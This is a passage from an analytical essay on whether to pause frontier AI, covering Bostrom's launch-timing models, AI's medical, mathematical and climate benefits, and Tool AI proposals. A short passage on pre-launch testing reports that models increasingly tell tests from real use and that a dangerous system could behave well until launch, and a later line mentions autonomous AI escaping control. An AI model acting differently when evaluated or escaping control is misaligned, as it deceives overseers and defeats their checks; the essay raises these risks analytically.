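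Tests could improve the decision about when to launch. In another version of the model, nobody knows whether the risk at the start of the pause is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Instead of fixing a launch date in advance, the best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and do more safety work after repeated failures.

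Tests can therefore lengthen or shorten the pause. In one scenario where AGI already exists, they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety research slows down less, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

Bostrom warns that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. The tests could also mislead. In his model, a dangerous system usually fails them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well until launch, a series of passes is much weaker evidence of safety than his model assumes.

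### Who gains and who bears the risk

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everybody's life. A patient with five years left would gain on average from any launch with a risk below 80% (1 − 5/25), but a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk was below 22% (1 − 70/90). Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

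Some people may feel that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life. On that view, the young deserve more weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom thinks this feeling comes mostly from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age today, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study suggesting that hospital patients aged 80 or over value the time they have left. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

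He also considers people's love for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He expects these two effects to roughly cancel out.

A harder problem is that the models give everybody the same long life after a successful launch. Readers objected that rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the average gain across 8 billion people would be about four and a half hours. If access were wider but still unequal, the average could hide the problem. For example, if 10% of people got 1,400 years and the rest got nothing, average life expectancy would rise at any risk below 77%, yet 90% of people would have taken the risk for no benefit. Bostrom's paper excludes the question of how countries and individuals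 would share the gains. That is reasonable for a paper on timing, but a government would have to consider the question before deciding to launch.

The models also include no outcome worse than death. One reader thought a small group in control of superintelligence might keep everybody else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are at all likely, every threshold in the paper is too high.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, and only the patient dies if it fails, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everybody, including people who had refused it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before a launch. He finds it shocking that the paper making the surgery comparison doesn't mention consent.

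Bostrom had answered a similar objection from another reader by saying that one can study how a decision would affect people without settling who should make it, just as a patient can ask about the risks of an operation before choosing. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result. The poll the Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 suggests most Americans would have refused that permission.

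Supporters of a halt face a version of the same problem, because a halt also binds gravely ill people who would gladly take the risk for a chance of a cure. But those people can't take the risk without exposing everyone else to it, which is a strong reason to let the public decide.

### How much depends on very long lives

Bostrom said he chose the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Some thought the figure far too low, since a superintelligence might extend life much further. He replied that even if people could live for a billion years, his fuller models don't always favour an immediate launch, because discounting and caution limit how much the distant years count.

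Assuming a shorter life expectancy after a successful launch changes the advice much more than assuming a longer one. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the timing formula would put the acceptable risk at about 6% instead of 19%. A risk that started at 50% and fell by 10% a year would take almost 20 years to reach 6%. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence largely curing ageing, not just improving treatment for the diseases that kill people now.

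The argument also depends on nothing else curing ageing first. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would be cut by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to see it anyway. In one of his scenarios, where AGI already exists and its risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rates, but 6.3 years if death rates fall at once to the level he expects after a successful launch. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it is almost 15 years.

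He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One reader found this a strange omission in a paper that models safety research in so much detail. The criticism is fair, because even a moderate chance of extending lives without superintelligence would lower the expected loss of life from waiting.

### People who may never exist

An extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The two moral views disagree about whether that is a loss in itself. In *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2009) sums up the person-affecting idea in the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If a couple decides not to have a child, there is no child who is worse off, so on this view nobody has suffered a loss.

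The strict person-affecting view is attractive because it protects living people from unlimited demands. On an impersonal view that adds up all good lives, the future could contain so many people that the interests of everybody alive today hardly count. The trouble is that if everybody became infertile but lived happily to old age, humanity would end, and on the strict person-affecting view the only thing wrong with that would be the disappointment of people who wanted humanity to continue.

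Bostrom is best known for the impersonal approach, under which safety matters far more than speed. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it makes human extinction less likely, because the future could be so long. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up only 1% of that time, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify it.

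The two papers can imply very different policies in the same situation. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it takes 59 years to reach 0.1%. On the impersonal view, waiting that long would be a tiny loss, as long as no other danger destroys humanity first. In the 2026 model, waiting would be a terrible choice because 77% of people alive today would be dead by then.

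Even a small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader reran the model with a starting extinction risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. The best wait rose from eight months to 11 years, which lowered the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to about 6%. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years on average.

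Many people probably do have such concerns. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the paper that people want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could include these wishes because existing people hold them, but the paper's models include only the length and quality of people's lives. Bostrom replied that AI might help people understand the world better. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed an analysis he had left out.

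People disagree about how strong that wish is. Bostrom argued that governments are closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend little on the distant future and leave large debts to later generations. Another reader pointed to plans for nuclear waste that cover hundreds of years. But people can reject the paper's conclusions without caring about future generations as much as themselves. In the reader's calculation, a willingness to give up 10% was enough.

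Häggström suspects that if most people were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would dismiss the bargain as absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. If he is right, though, an expert who launched superintelligence for people's own good would be overruling them.

In the same essay, Häggström accuses Bostrom of protecting himself with a "deniability clause". He argues that a passage limiting the paper to existing people would let Bostrom disown any reckless policy that others base on it. The charge is only partly fair. The paper states the limitation in its abstract and conclusion, and philosophers often work out the implications of views they don't fully hold. Bostrom told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of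 a more plausible position. However, people can easily repeat the surgery comparison without the limitation. Kulveit predicted that they would, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

Häggström also has concerns about the impersonal view. In a 2016 book he worried that politicians might take literally Bostrom's earlier claim that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A government that believed this could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Häggström's two criticisms are consistent because in both he objects to letting one moral theory decide a question that affects everybody.

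### When the benefit is wealth

The economist Charles Jones studies a different benefit, faster economic growth, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner decides how long to use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. The planner's choice depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let life at today's income be worth 6 units, and let every doubling of income add the same amount of value. After *T* years of using AI, the expected value of life is

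e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*).

This starts at 6, peaks at 6.7 after 40 years and then declines, so the planner should use AI for 40 years and then stop. By then incomes are 55 times as high, but the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 33%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never use AI at all.

Now suppose that extra income loses its value faster, so that life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's. Life is still worth 6 at today's income, but no amount of money can make it worth more than 7. With a 1% yearly risk, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%. Even unlimited wealth tomorrow would justify at most a 14% risk (1 − 6/7).

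Longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do. In this example, doubling everybody's lifespan at today's income would double the value of life from 6 to 12, which would justify a risk of up to 50%. In Jones's model, too, the planner can accept a much higher total risk if AI also lowers death rates. For people who already live comfortably, the case for taking a large risk with superintelligence therefore depends mainly on how much it could improve medicine and whether safer tools could do the same.

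## Which benefits depend on more powerful AI

A halt gives up only the benefits that existing AI, specialised AI and ordinary research would not deliver. If a drug company can find a treatment with a program that designs molecules, patients don't need superintelligence to get it. The benefits lost also depend on when the halt begins. MIRI's proposed agreement would let people keep using existing models, so a halt that began now would leave the world with far more capable AI than one that began in 2023.

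### How AI might compress a century of biology

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest account of what might be lost if AI development stopped. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. A developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that such AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

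1. A very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
2. The main thing holding these discoveries back is a shortage of talented researchers.
3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.
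4. AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often, and most other progress in medicine would follow.

To support the second step, Amodei points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that good ideas are scarce, although looking back only at successes misses the clever ideas that failed.

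The last step is weaker. Researchers showed in 2012 how to edit genes with CRISPR, but regulators did not approve a treatment based on it until late 2023. Most of the work needed to produce that treatment came after the initial idea.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, and he lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what researchers may do. Some things are physically impossible. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with each task, because it may help little when something else is lacking. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots.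 He thinks AI would find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing cell experiments to replace slow animal tests.

### Cures that people would find anyway

Amodei describes powerful AI as bringing forward progress that human biologists would otherwise make later in the century. He thinks, for example, that researchers are on track to cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years even without AI. If he is right, a permanent halt would delay most of the cures by decades but not prevent them.

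Suppose ordinary research would find a certain cure in 50 years, and powerful AI would make research ten times as fast. The cure would then arrive in 5 years, so a permanent halt would delay it by 45 years. A two-year pause would delay it by slightly less than two years, since ordinary research would continue in the meantime. Millions of people could die during a 45-year delay, so the loss from a permanent halt could be large even though the cure would eventually be found without AI. The size of that loss depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. If AI only doubled the pace, the cure would take 25 years, and a permanent halt would delay it by 25 years instead of 45.

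Amodei's list of predictions also includes evidence of what medicine is already achieving. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what more powerful AI could add.

| Promised benefit | Progress without more powerful AI | What more powerful AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease | Vaccines, including mRNA vaccines that researchers can adapt quickly | Faster design, though poverty would still limit who gets the vaccines |
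| An end to most cancer | Death rates that fall by about 2% a year, and cures for some leukaemias | Decades of time, and treatment fitted to each patient's tumour |
| Cures for most genetic disease | Embryo screening and early gene-editing treatments | Safer editing for people who are already ill |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Little, because nobody fully understands the cause | Possibly the crucial discovery |
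| A human lifespan of about 150 years | Drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% | Probably most of the benefit |

If cancer death rates keep falling by 2% a year, they will be 87% lower after a century (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13). At that pace, the 95% reduction that Amodei hopes for would take about 148 years.

### What specialised AI has done for patients

The best evidence that AI already improves medical care comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In one, AI sent each X-ray to either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every X-ray without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught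 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to earlier results from the trial covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these are often dangerous ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. That is 12% fewer, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is good evidence that AI finds more cancers with less work, but it does not yet show that fewer women die.

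None of this needed a frontier model. The AI was a specialised program for reading X-rays, and the trial began more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A halt to frontier AI development in 2021 would not have affected the trial.

Drug design is further from helping patients. Rentosertib, a pill for a lung-scarring disease that usually kills within a few years, is the clearest case of a drug that originated with AI. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed it, used one AI program to pick out a protein that drives the scarring and another to design a molecule that blocks it. In a trial with 71 patients in China, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose, and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. Each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients, so the difference could shrink in a larger trial.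 The company announced a larger trial in July 2026, in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

The latest large trial of a drug credited to AI had a stronger result, but the credit is doubtful. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for a rival pill, as Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026*. American regulators should decide on it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverer, Nimbus, used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But the protein it acts on was already a known target, and Nimbus's head of research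 rejects the description "first AI-approved drug" for a compound that the company identified in 2020.

Both drugs came from specialised software and are among the successes. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in the first phase of trials, but that the advantage may not last in later phases. One candidate, for the nerve disease ALS, failed in an early trial. By October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI.

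### What frontier models have added

Mathematics provides much better evidence for the other side. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the language's community certified it the next day. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of certain objects in number theory. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026), a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini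 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These proofs did need frontier models. If governments had stopped all training beyond the level of GPT-4 in 2023, as PauseAI wanted, mathematicians would probably not have them yet. But if a halt began now, mathematicians would keep the proofs and could go on using the models that produced them.

The proofs are less useful for predicting what AI will do for medicine, because biologists can't check whether a drug works without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. A computer can check a proof without that wait, so an AI system can quickly discard thousands of failed attempts. In Amodei's terms, the returns to intelligence are unusually high in mathematics.

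The economic benefits of AI are still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that data centre construction has so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the construction money is spent on imports, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

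Much data centre construction depends on frontier AI, because companies build the centres partly to train and run ever better models. A halt would probably reduce construction quickly and lose investors and builders money. But the benefits argument is about the wealth that comes from using AI, and building data centres is spending in the hope of that wealth. Companies still learning to use today's models could keep raising their productivity during a halt.

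### Where more intelligence may not help

After a medicine is designed, it has to pass through several slow stages. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug research, reports that Insilico took 18 months to get from choosing a target to choosing a drug candidate, compared with an industry norm of three to five years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another of his 2026 essays, Amodei says that getting a drug candidate through the regulatory process usually takes another seven to eight years.

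At the midpoint of each range, the whole process takes about 11.5 years. Insilico's saving of 2.5 years shortens it by 22%. Even if AI could find the perfect candidate in an afternoon, the process would still take 7.5 years, only 35% less. Regulators will decide on zasocitinib, for example, about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound.

Most drugs also fail in trials. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, which tests safety. About 33% of those pass the second, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass the third, which tests it on large numbers of patients. Together, these rates mean that about 6% or 7% of drugs pass all three phases. If AI raised the first rate from 70% to 90%, the total would rise to only about 8%, whereas doubling the second rate would raise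 it to about 13%. So far, AI-discovered drugs have shown an advantage in the first phase, where improvement raises the total less.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the size of a drug's effect relative to the differences between patients. So a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators can also move quickly when a treatment is clearly effective. They approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects very good drugs to be delayed by about a year in total.

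His 2026 essay adds that AI may soon replace some of the tests themselves. It could predict whether a drug is toxic, reducing the need for animal tests, or choose the dose in advance. It could also simulate the patients who would otherwise take a placebo, or find early signs in the blood that predict a long-term result. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting such methods, and warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" the system.

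This answers part of the problem. Better drugs would shorten many trials, and some slow steps might have faster substitutes. But simulations have to be checked against results from real patients before regulators can trust them, and some harms appear only after years of use. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A drug that needs the usual seven or eight years would have to enter the process by 2028 or 2029 to reach patients before that period ends.

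Governments could also make some of these reforms without more powerful AI. They approved the Covid vaccines quickly because the need was urgent and the vaccines worked well. If much of the delay is unnecessary bureaucracy, as Amodei believes, removing it would save lives even if AI development stopped. Benefits that depend on changing the rules for trials therefore can't be attributed entirely to more powerful AI.

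A new treatment must then be manufactured and made available to patients. One of Amodei's examples is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogramme them to attack a cancer. Technicians have to prepare each patient's cells separately, so a better design isn't enough without the laboratories and staff to produce it. AI could help here as well, by running robots or doing the expert analysis that makes individual cancer treatment so expensive today, but new laboratories would still take time to build.

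Amodei says that once companies have developed a medicine, people generally get to use it. That is broadly true in rich countries, but less so elsewhere. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although drugs that cure it have existed since the middle of the twentieth century. Most patients need a diagnosis, a clinic and a steady supply of pills more than a new discovery. Amodei accepts that poverty and inequality will affect whether the world can get rid of infectious disease completely.

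### Keeping the tools without superintelligence

Aguirre answers the benefits argument by proposing to keep AI tools and forgo systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, likewise argues that people can get most of what they want from AI through tools they control. A good example of such a tool is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that researchers had worked on for decades, and its creators won a Nobel Prize, yet it has no general abilities such as writing an email or making a plan.

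Amodei considers this picture of AI a misconception. He expects the great acceleration to come from AI that acts as a "virtual biologist" and does nearly everything biologists do, from inventing methods to running experiments. He thinks AlphaFold proves only that AI can beat human experts at an important problem. His powerful AI has all three of the properties that Aguirre would not allow together in one system. If Amodei is right about where the acceleration comes from, Aguirre's policy would give up much of it.

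The medical record so far supports Aguirre's view, since specialised software produced the screening results and both of the leading drugs. But that record is a poor guide to the future, because drugs take so long to test that those now in late trials were designed when general models were of little use to chemists. Even an excellent drug designed with a general model in 2026 might not reach patients until the 2030s. Mathematics has no such delay, and general models have already achieved results there that specialised ones had not.

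The choice is less stark than it looks, because Aguirre's Tool AI can be both general and highly intelligent as long as people supervise it closely. The mathematical proofs are borderline cases. Pagano guided DeepMind's agents, and Alpöge guided Claude until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A rule requiring a human guide might have permitted much of this work. But Alpöge's remark suggests that as an AI becomes better than its supervisor, supervision gets harder to maintain and requiring it means giving up more.

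A system that can design experiments, order materials and work unsupervised for weeks could speed up the search for a cure, but the same abilities could help somebody make a biological weapon or help the system escape control. Tool AI therefore gives up some speed in return for more safety. If trials and factories limit how fast new drugs reach patients, using a supervised tool that finds good drugs a little more slowly would delay treatment very little, but the delay would be much longer if AI can get around those limits.

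The loss from forgoing more powerful AI would probably be greatest for curing ageing, the benefit on which Bostrom's case for hurrying largely depends. No existing tool comes close to a cure, which may need many separate discoveries. Evidence also takes longest to gather for ageing, because researchers testing a drug may need decades to see whether people live longer. Amodei thinks the most important missing piece might be a reliable biological measure of how fast a person is ageing, which would let researchers judge a treatment much sooner. Finding such a measure mostly requires analysing data from many people, and a specialised AI system might be able to do it.

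## Climate change as a reason not to stop AI

People who cite climate change as a reason not to halt AI may be making either of two arguments. The practical argument is that AI will cut greenhouse gas emissions, and it depends on evidence about power grids, farms and cars. The strategic argument is that superintelligence would protect humanity from many dangers, including climate change, so every year without it leaves people exposed for longer. That argument depends on how the danger of building superintelligence compares with the dangers it would remove, and someone could accept it even if AI had never reduced emissions.

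### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt made the best-known version of the practical argument in early October 2024, when he said he would rather bet on AI than constrain it, according to Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024). He didn't deny that data centres use a great deal of power. He wanted better batteries and power lines, and expected companies to save electricity because it is expensive, according to Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers*. But he thought AI's needs would outweigh these measures, and ITPro reports him saying that "we're not going to get there through conservation".

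Schmidt compared only two options: building AI freely, or constraining it and still having the climate problem. A government could also limit frontier AI, keep using existing AI, and cut emissions by other means. He also treated the climate goals as ones the world either hits or misses. A world that misses its goal of 1.5°C may still end up at 1.7°C or at 3°C, and 3°C would do far more harm.

By July 2025 he sounded less sure of the outcome. "We certainly don't know what superintelligence will bring," he said, though he still wanted the world to plan enough energy for it. Fortune (2025) also quotes Sam Altman's remark that an energy breakthrough "is essential for AI's future". Altman, who has invested in a nuclear fusion company, had listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs, but his remark suggests that AI may need a breakthrough in clean power before it can produce one.

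### How much carbon AI could save

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that widespread adoption of existing AI applications could lower CO₂ emissions in 2035 by 1,400 million tonnes (IEA, *AI and climate change*). That is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The savings would come from many small improvements. For example, better control of heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10%, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient. The estimate excludes breakthrough discoveries.

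The agency doesn't predict that this will happen. It found no momentum towards widespread adoption and warned that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. In its later survey of energy companies, the biggest barrier to adoption was a lack of digital skills.

The economist Nicholas Stern is more optimistic. In *Green and intelligent*, published on Google's website, Stern (2024) wrote that AI and machine learning could give the world a chance to keep warming within 1.5°C. In a research paper with the same main title, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI could reduce emissions in three sectors that together produce nearly half of the global total. They scored low-carbon products on price, appeal and ease of access, with and without help from AI, and used the adoption curves of similar technologies to turn the scores into market shares for 2035. The table converts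 all greenhouse gases to the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming.

| Sector | What AI is assumed to do | Yearly saving by 2035, in billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Manage grids better, so that solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and, in the higher estimate, as cheap as the originals | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Help people share vehicles, and find cheaper batteries | 0.5 to 0.6 |
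| Total | | 3.2 to 5.4 |

More than half of the highest total comes from food. To reach it, substitutes would have to win 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. Stern and colleagues assume that AI will solve the problems of taste and cost, then calculate the results. This is a legitimate way to explore a possibility, but it isn't evidence that AI will solve those problems. Outsiders can't easily check the calculation because the data are available only on request.

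Their total is two to four times the IEA's, mainly because they include farming and assume much larger gains from solar and wind. Both estimates describe what AI could save under favourable conditions, so neither is a forecast.

### What data centres emit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the IEA expects this to double to 950 by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000. The IEA expects the resulting CO₂ emissions to rise by 70% by then (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). In 2030, natural gas will supply around 60% of the power for American data centres, and coal will supply nearly half of the power for AI data centres in China.

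These emissions are growing fast from a low level. The 2026 update projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 1% of the 35 billion tonnes the world emitted by burning fuel in 2024. In the IEA's 2025 scenario for rapid AI adoption, emissions reached 500 million tonnes. Stern and colleagues give a range of 400 million to 1.6 billion.

By the IEA's figures, AI could save 1,400 million tonnes of emissions, four times what data centres are likely to emit. But if data centres emit as much as the highest figure from Stern and colleagues, AI would add to emissions overall, even with those savings. Companies are already building the data centres, whereas most of the savings depend on decisions that millions of businesses and households haven't made. IEA analysts wrote in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia that fears that AI will greatly worsen climate change appear overstated, as do hopes that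 AI alone will solve it.

Data centre emissions are not a strong reason for a halt either. Data centres also store files and stream video, and people would keep using existing AI models during a halt. In 2025 the IEA attributed only about 15% of data centre demand to AI, though it called that figure highly uncertain and expected AI to cause much of the growth.

### When efficiency increases demand

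When a technology makes something cheaper to use, people often use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If AI cut the fuel a car burns per kilometre by 10% and people then drove 4% more, the saving would shrink to about 6% (1 − 0.9 × 1.04). If they drove 12% more, they would burn slightly more fuel than before. The IEA warns that self-driving cars could cause a rebound by drawing passengers away from buses and trains.

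The effect can be strong, as AI itself shows. In recent years, the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually. Yet the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, because more people used AI and they gave it harder work. Making a video or completing a long task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as writing a short answer.

Faster economic growth could also offset the savings. The IEA's 2026 update estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use by 2035, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them, but that growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in the same year. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, but they are close enough that the net saving could be zero. The extra demand would do less harm if clean power met it. The agency also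 thinks energy policy affects demand far more than growth from AI does.

Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects. They also ignore AI's effect on polluting industries, although oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract more fuel. They suggest that counting helpful rebounds, such as spare energy being used to capture carbon, would make the savings larger. That may be true, but they would have to count harmful rebounds as well.

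### Which kind of AI saves carbon

The IEA counted existing applications when it estimated the savings, and Stern and colleagues considered AI "in its current format and applications". So most of what they describe, such as forecasting the wind or balancing a grid, could go ahead during a halt to frontier AI. The main exceptions are discoveries of new proteins and battery materials, and even there the leading examples are specialised programs. One is Google DeepMind's GNoME, which proposed more than two million crystal structures that might be useful in batteries or solar panels.

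In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims by the AI industry and its supporters that AI benefits the climate. Joshi, an analyst who has worked with renewable energy companies, took the claims from eight prominent sources, including reports by Google, Microsoft and the IEA. He classified 97% as claims about "traditional" AI, such as programs that predict the weather or analyze satellite images. Only four concerned general chatbots and similar products, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. Of the 154 claims, 26% cited published academic work and 36% cited nothing.

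He found that some of the claims had little evidence behind them. Google had long said that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. The figure came from a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Google also said that a tool that maps sunlight on roofs had helped avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions. That was the full benefit of the solar panels, including those that people would have installed without the tool.

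Joshi counted claims but did not measure how many tonnes of emissions each involved, and he left out the modelling behind the largest estimates. His "traditional" category includes narrow-purpose language models, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports. He also misdescribes Stern and colleagues' result as a 36% cut in global emissions. They wrote that AI could bring the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path for cutting emissions, which is a much smaller change.

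Joshi's main finding still matters to the debate over a halt, because it shows people using the record of one technology to defend another. He quotes David Rolnick, a co-founder of the nonprofit Climate Change AI, who complains that the programs useful for the climate are usually not the ones that use a lot of power, as ChatGPT does. Rolnick thinks people could have the useful programs without the power-intensive ones. The linguist Emily Bender similarly objects that people use the benefits of specific tools to justify building AGI. Leach draws on Bender's work in her study of the Senate hearings, where witnesses made similar climate promises.

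A supporter of frontier AI can reply that past claims are a poor guide to what more capable AI would do. A system that could run a whole research programme might invent a cheap fusion reactor or a far better way to remove CO₂ from the air, and neither Joshi nor the IEA tried to estimate the effect of such inventions. General models have already proved theorems that specialised programs had not. This is the best version of the practical argument, but it relies on a hoped-for invention rather than documented savings, and nobody knows how much that invention would help or when it would arrive.

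### Whether the world lacks inventions or policies

Such an invention would help most if missing technology were the main obstacle. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* concludes that the move to clean energy is "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". Solar panels, batteries and electric cars keep spreading faster than expected. The obstacles include tariffs, slow grid connections and old coal plants still open in Asia.

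*Global Energy Outlook 2026*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, supports the same conclusion. Wind and solar grew from almost nothing in 2000 to nearly 15% of the world's electricity in 2024, but keeping up the recent pace will probably require sustained government support. At the United Nations climate talks in November 2026, countries failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035, even though they already had the heat pumps and electric cars to pursue it.

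The picture is less clear for steel, cement, aviation and shipping. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emission cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations in 2023. AI could help make these technologies cheaper, but they have already been invented, and they mostly need money, factories and customers who will pay for a cleaner product.

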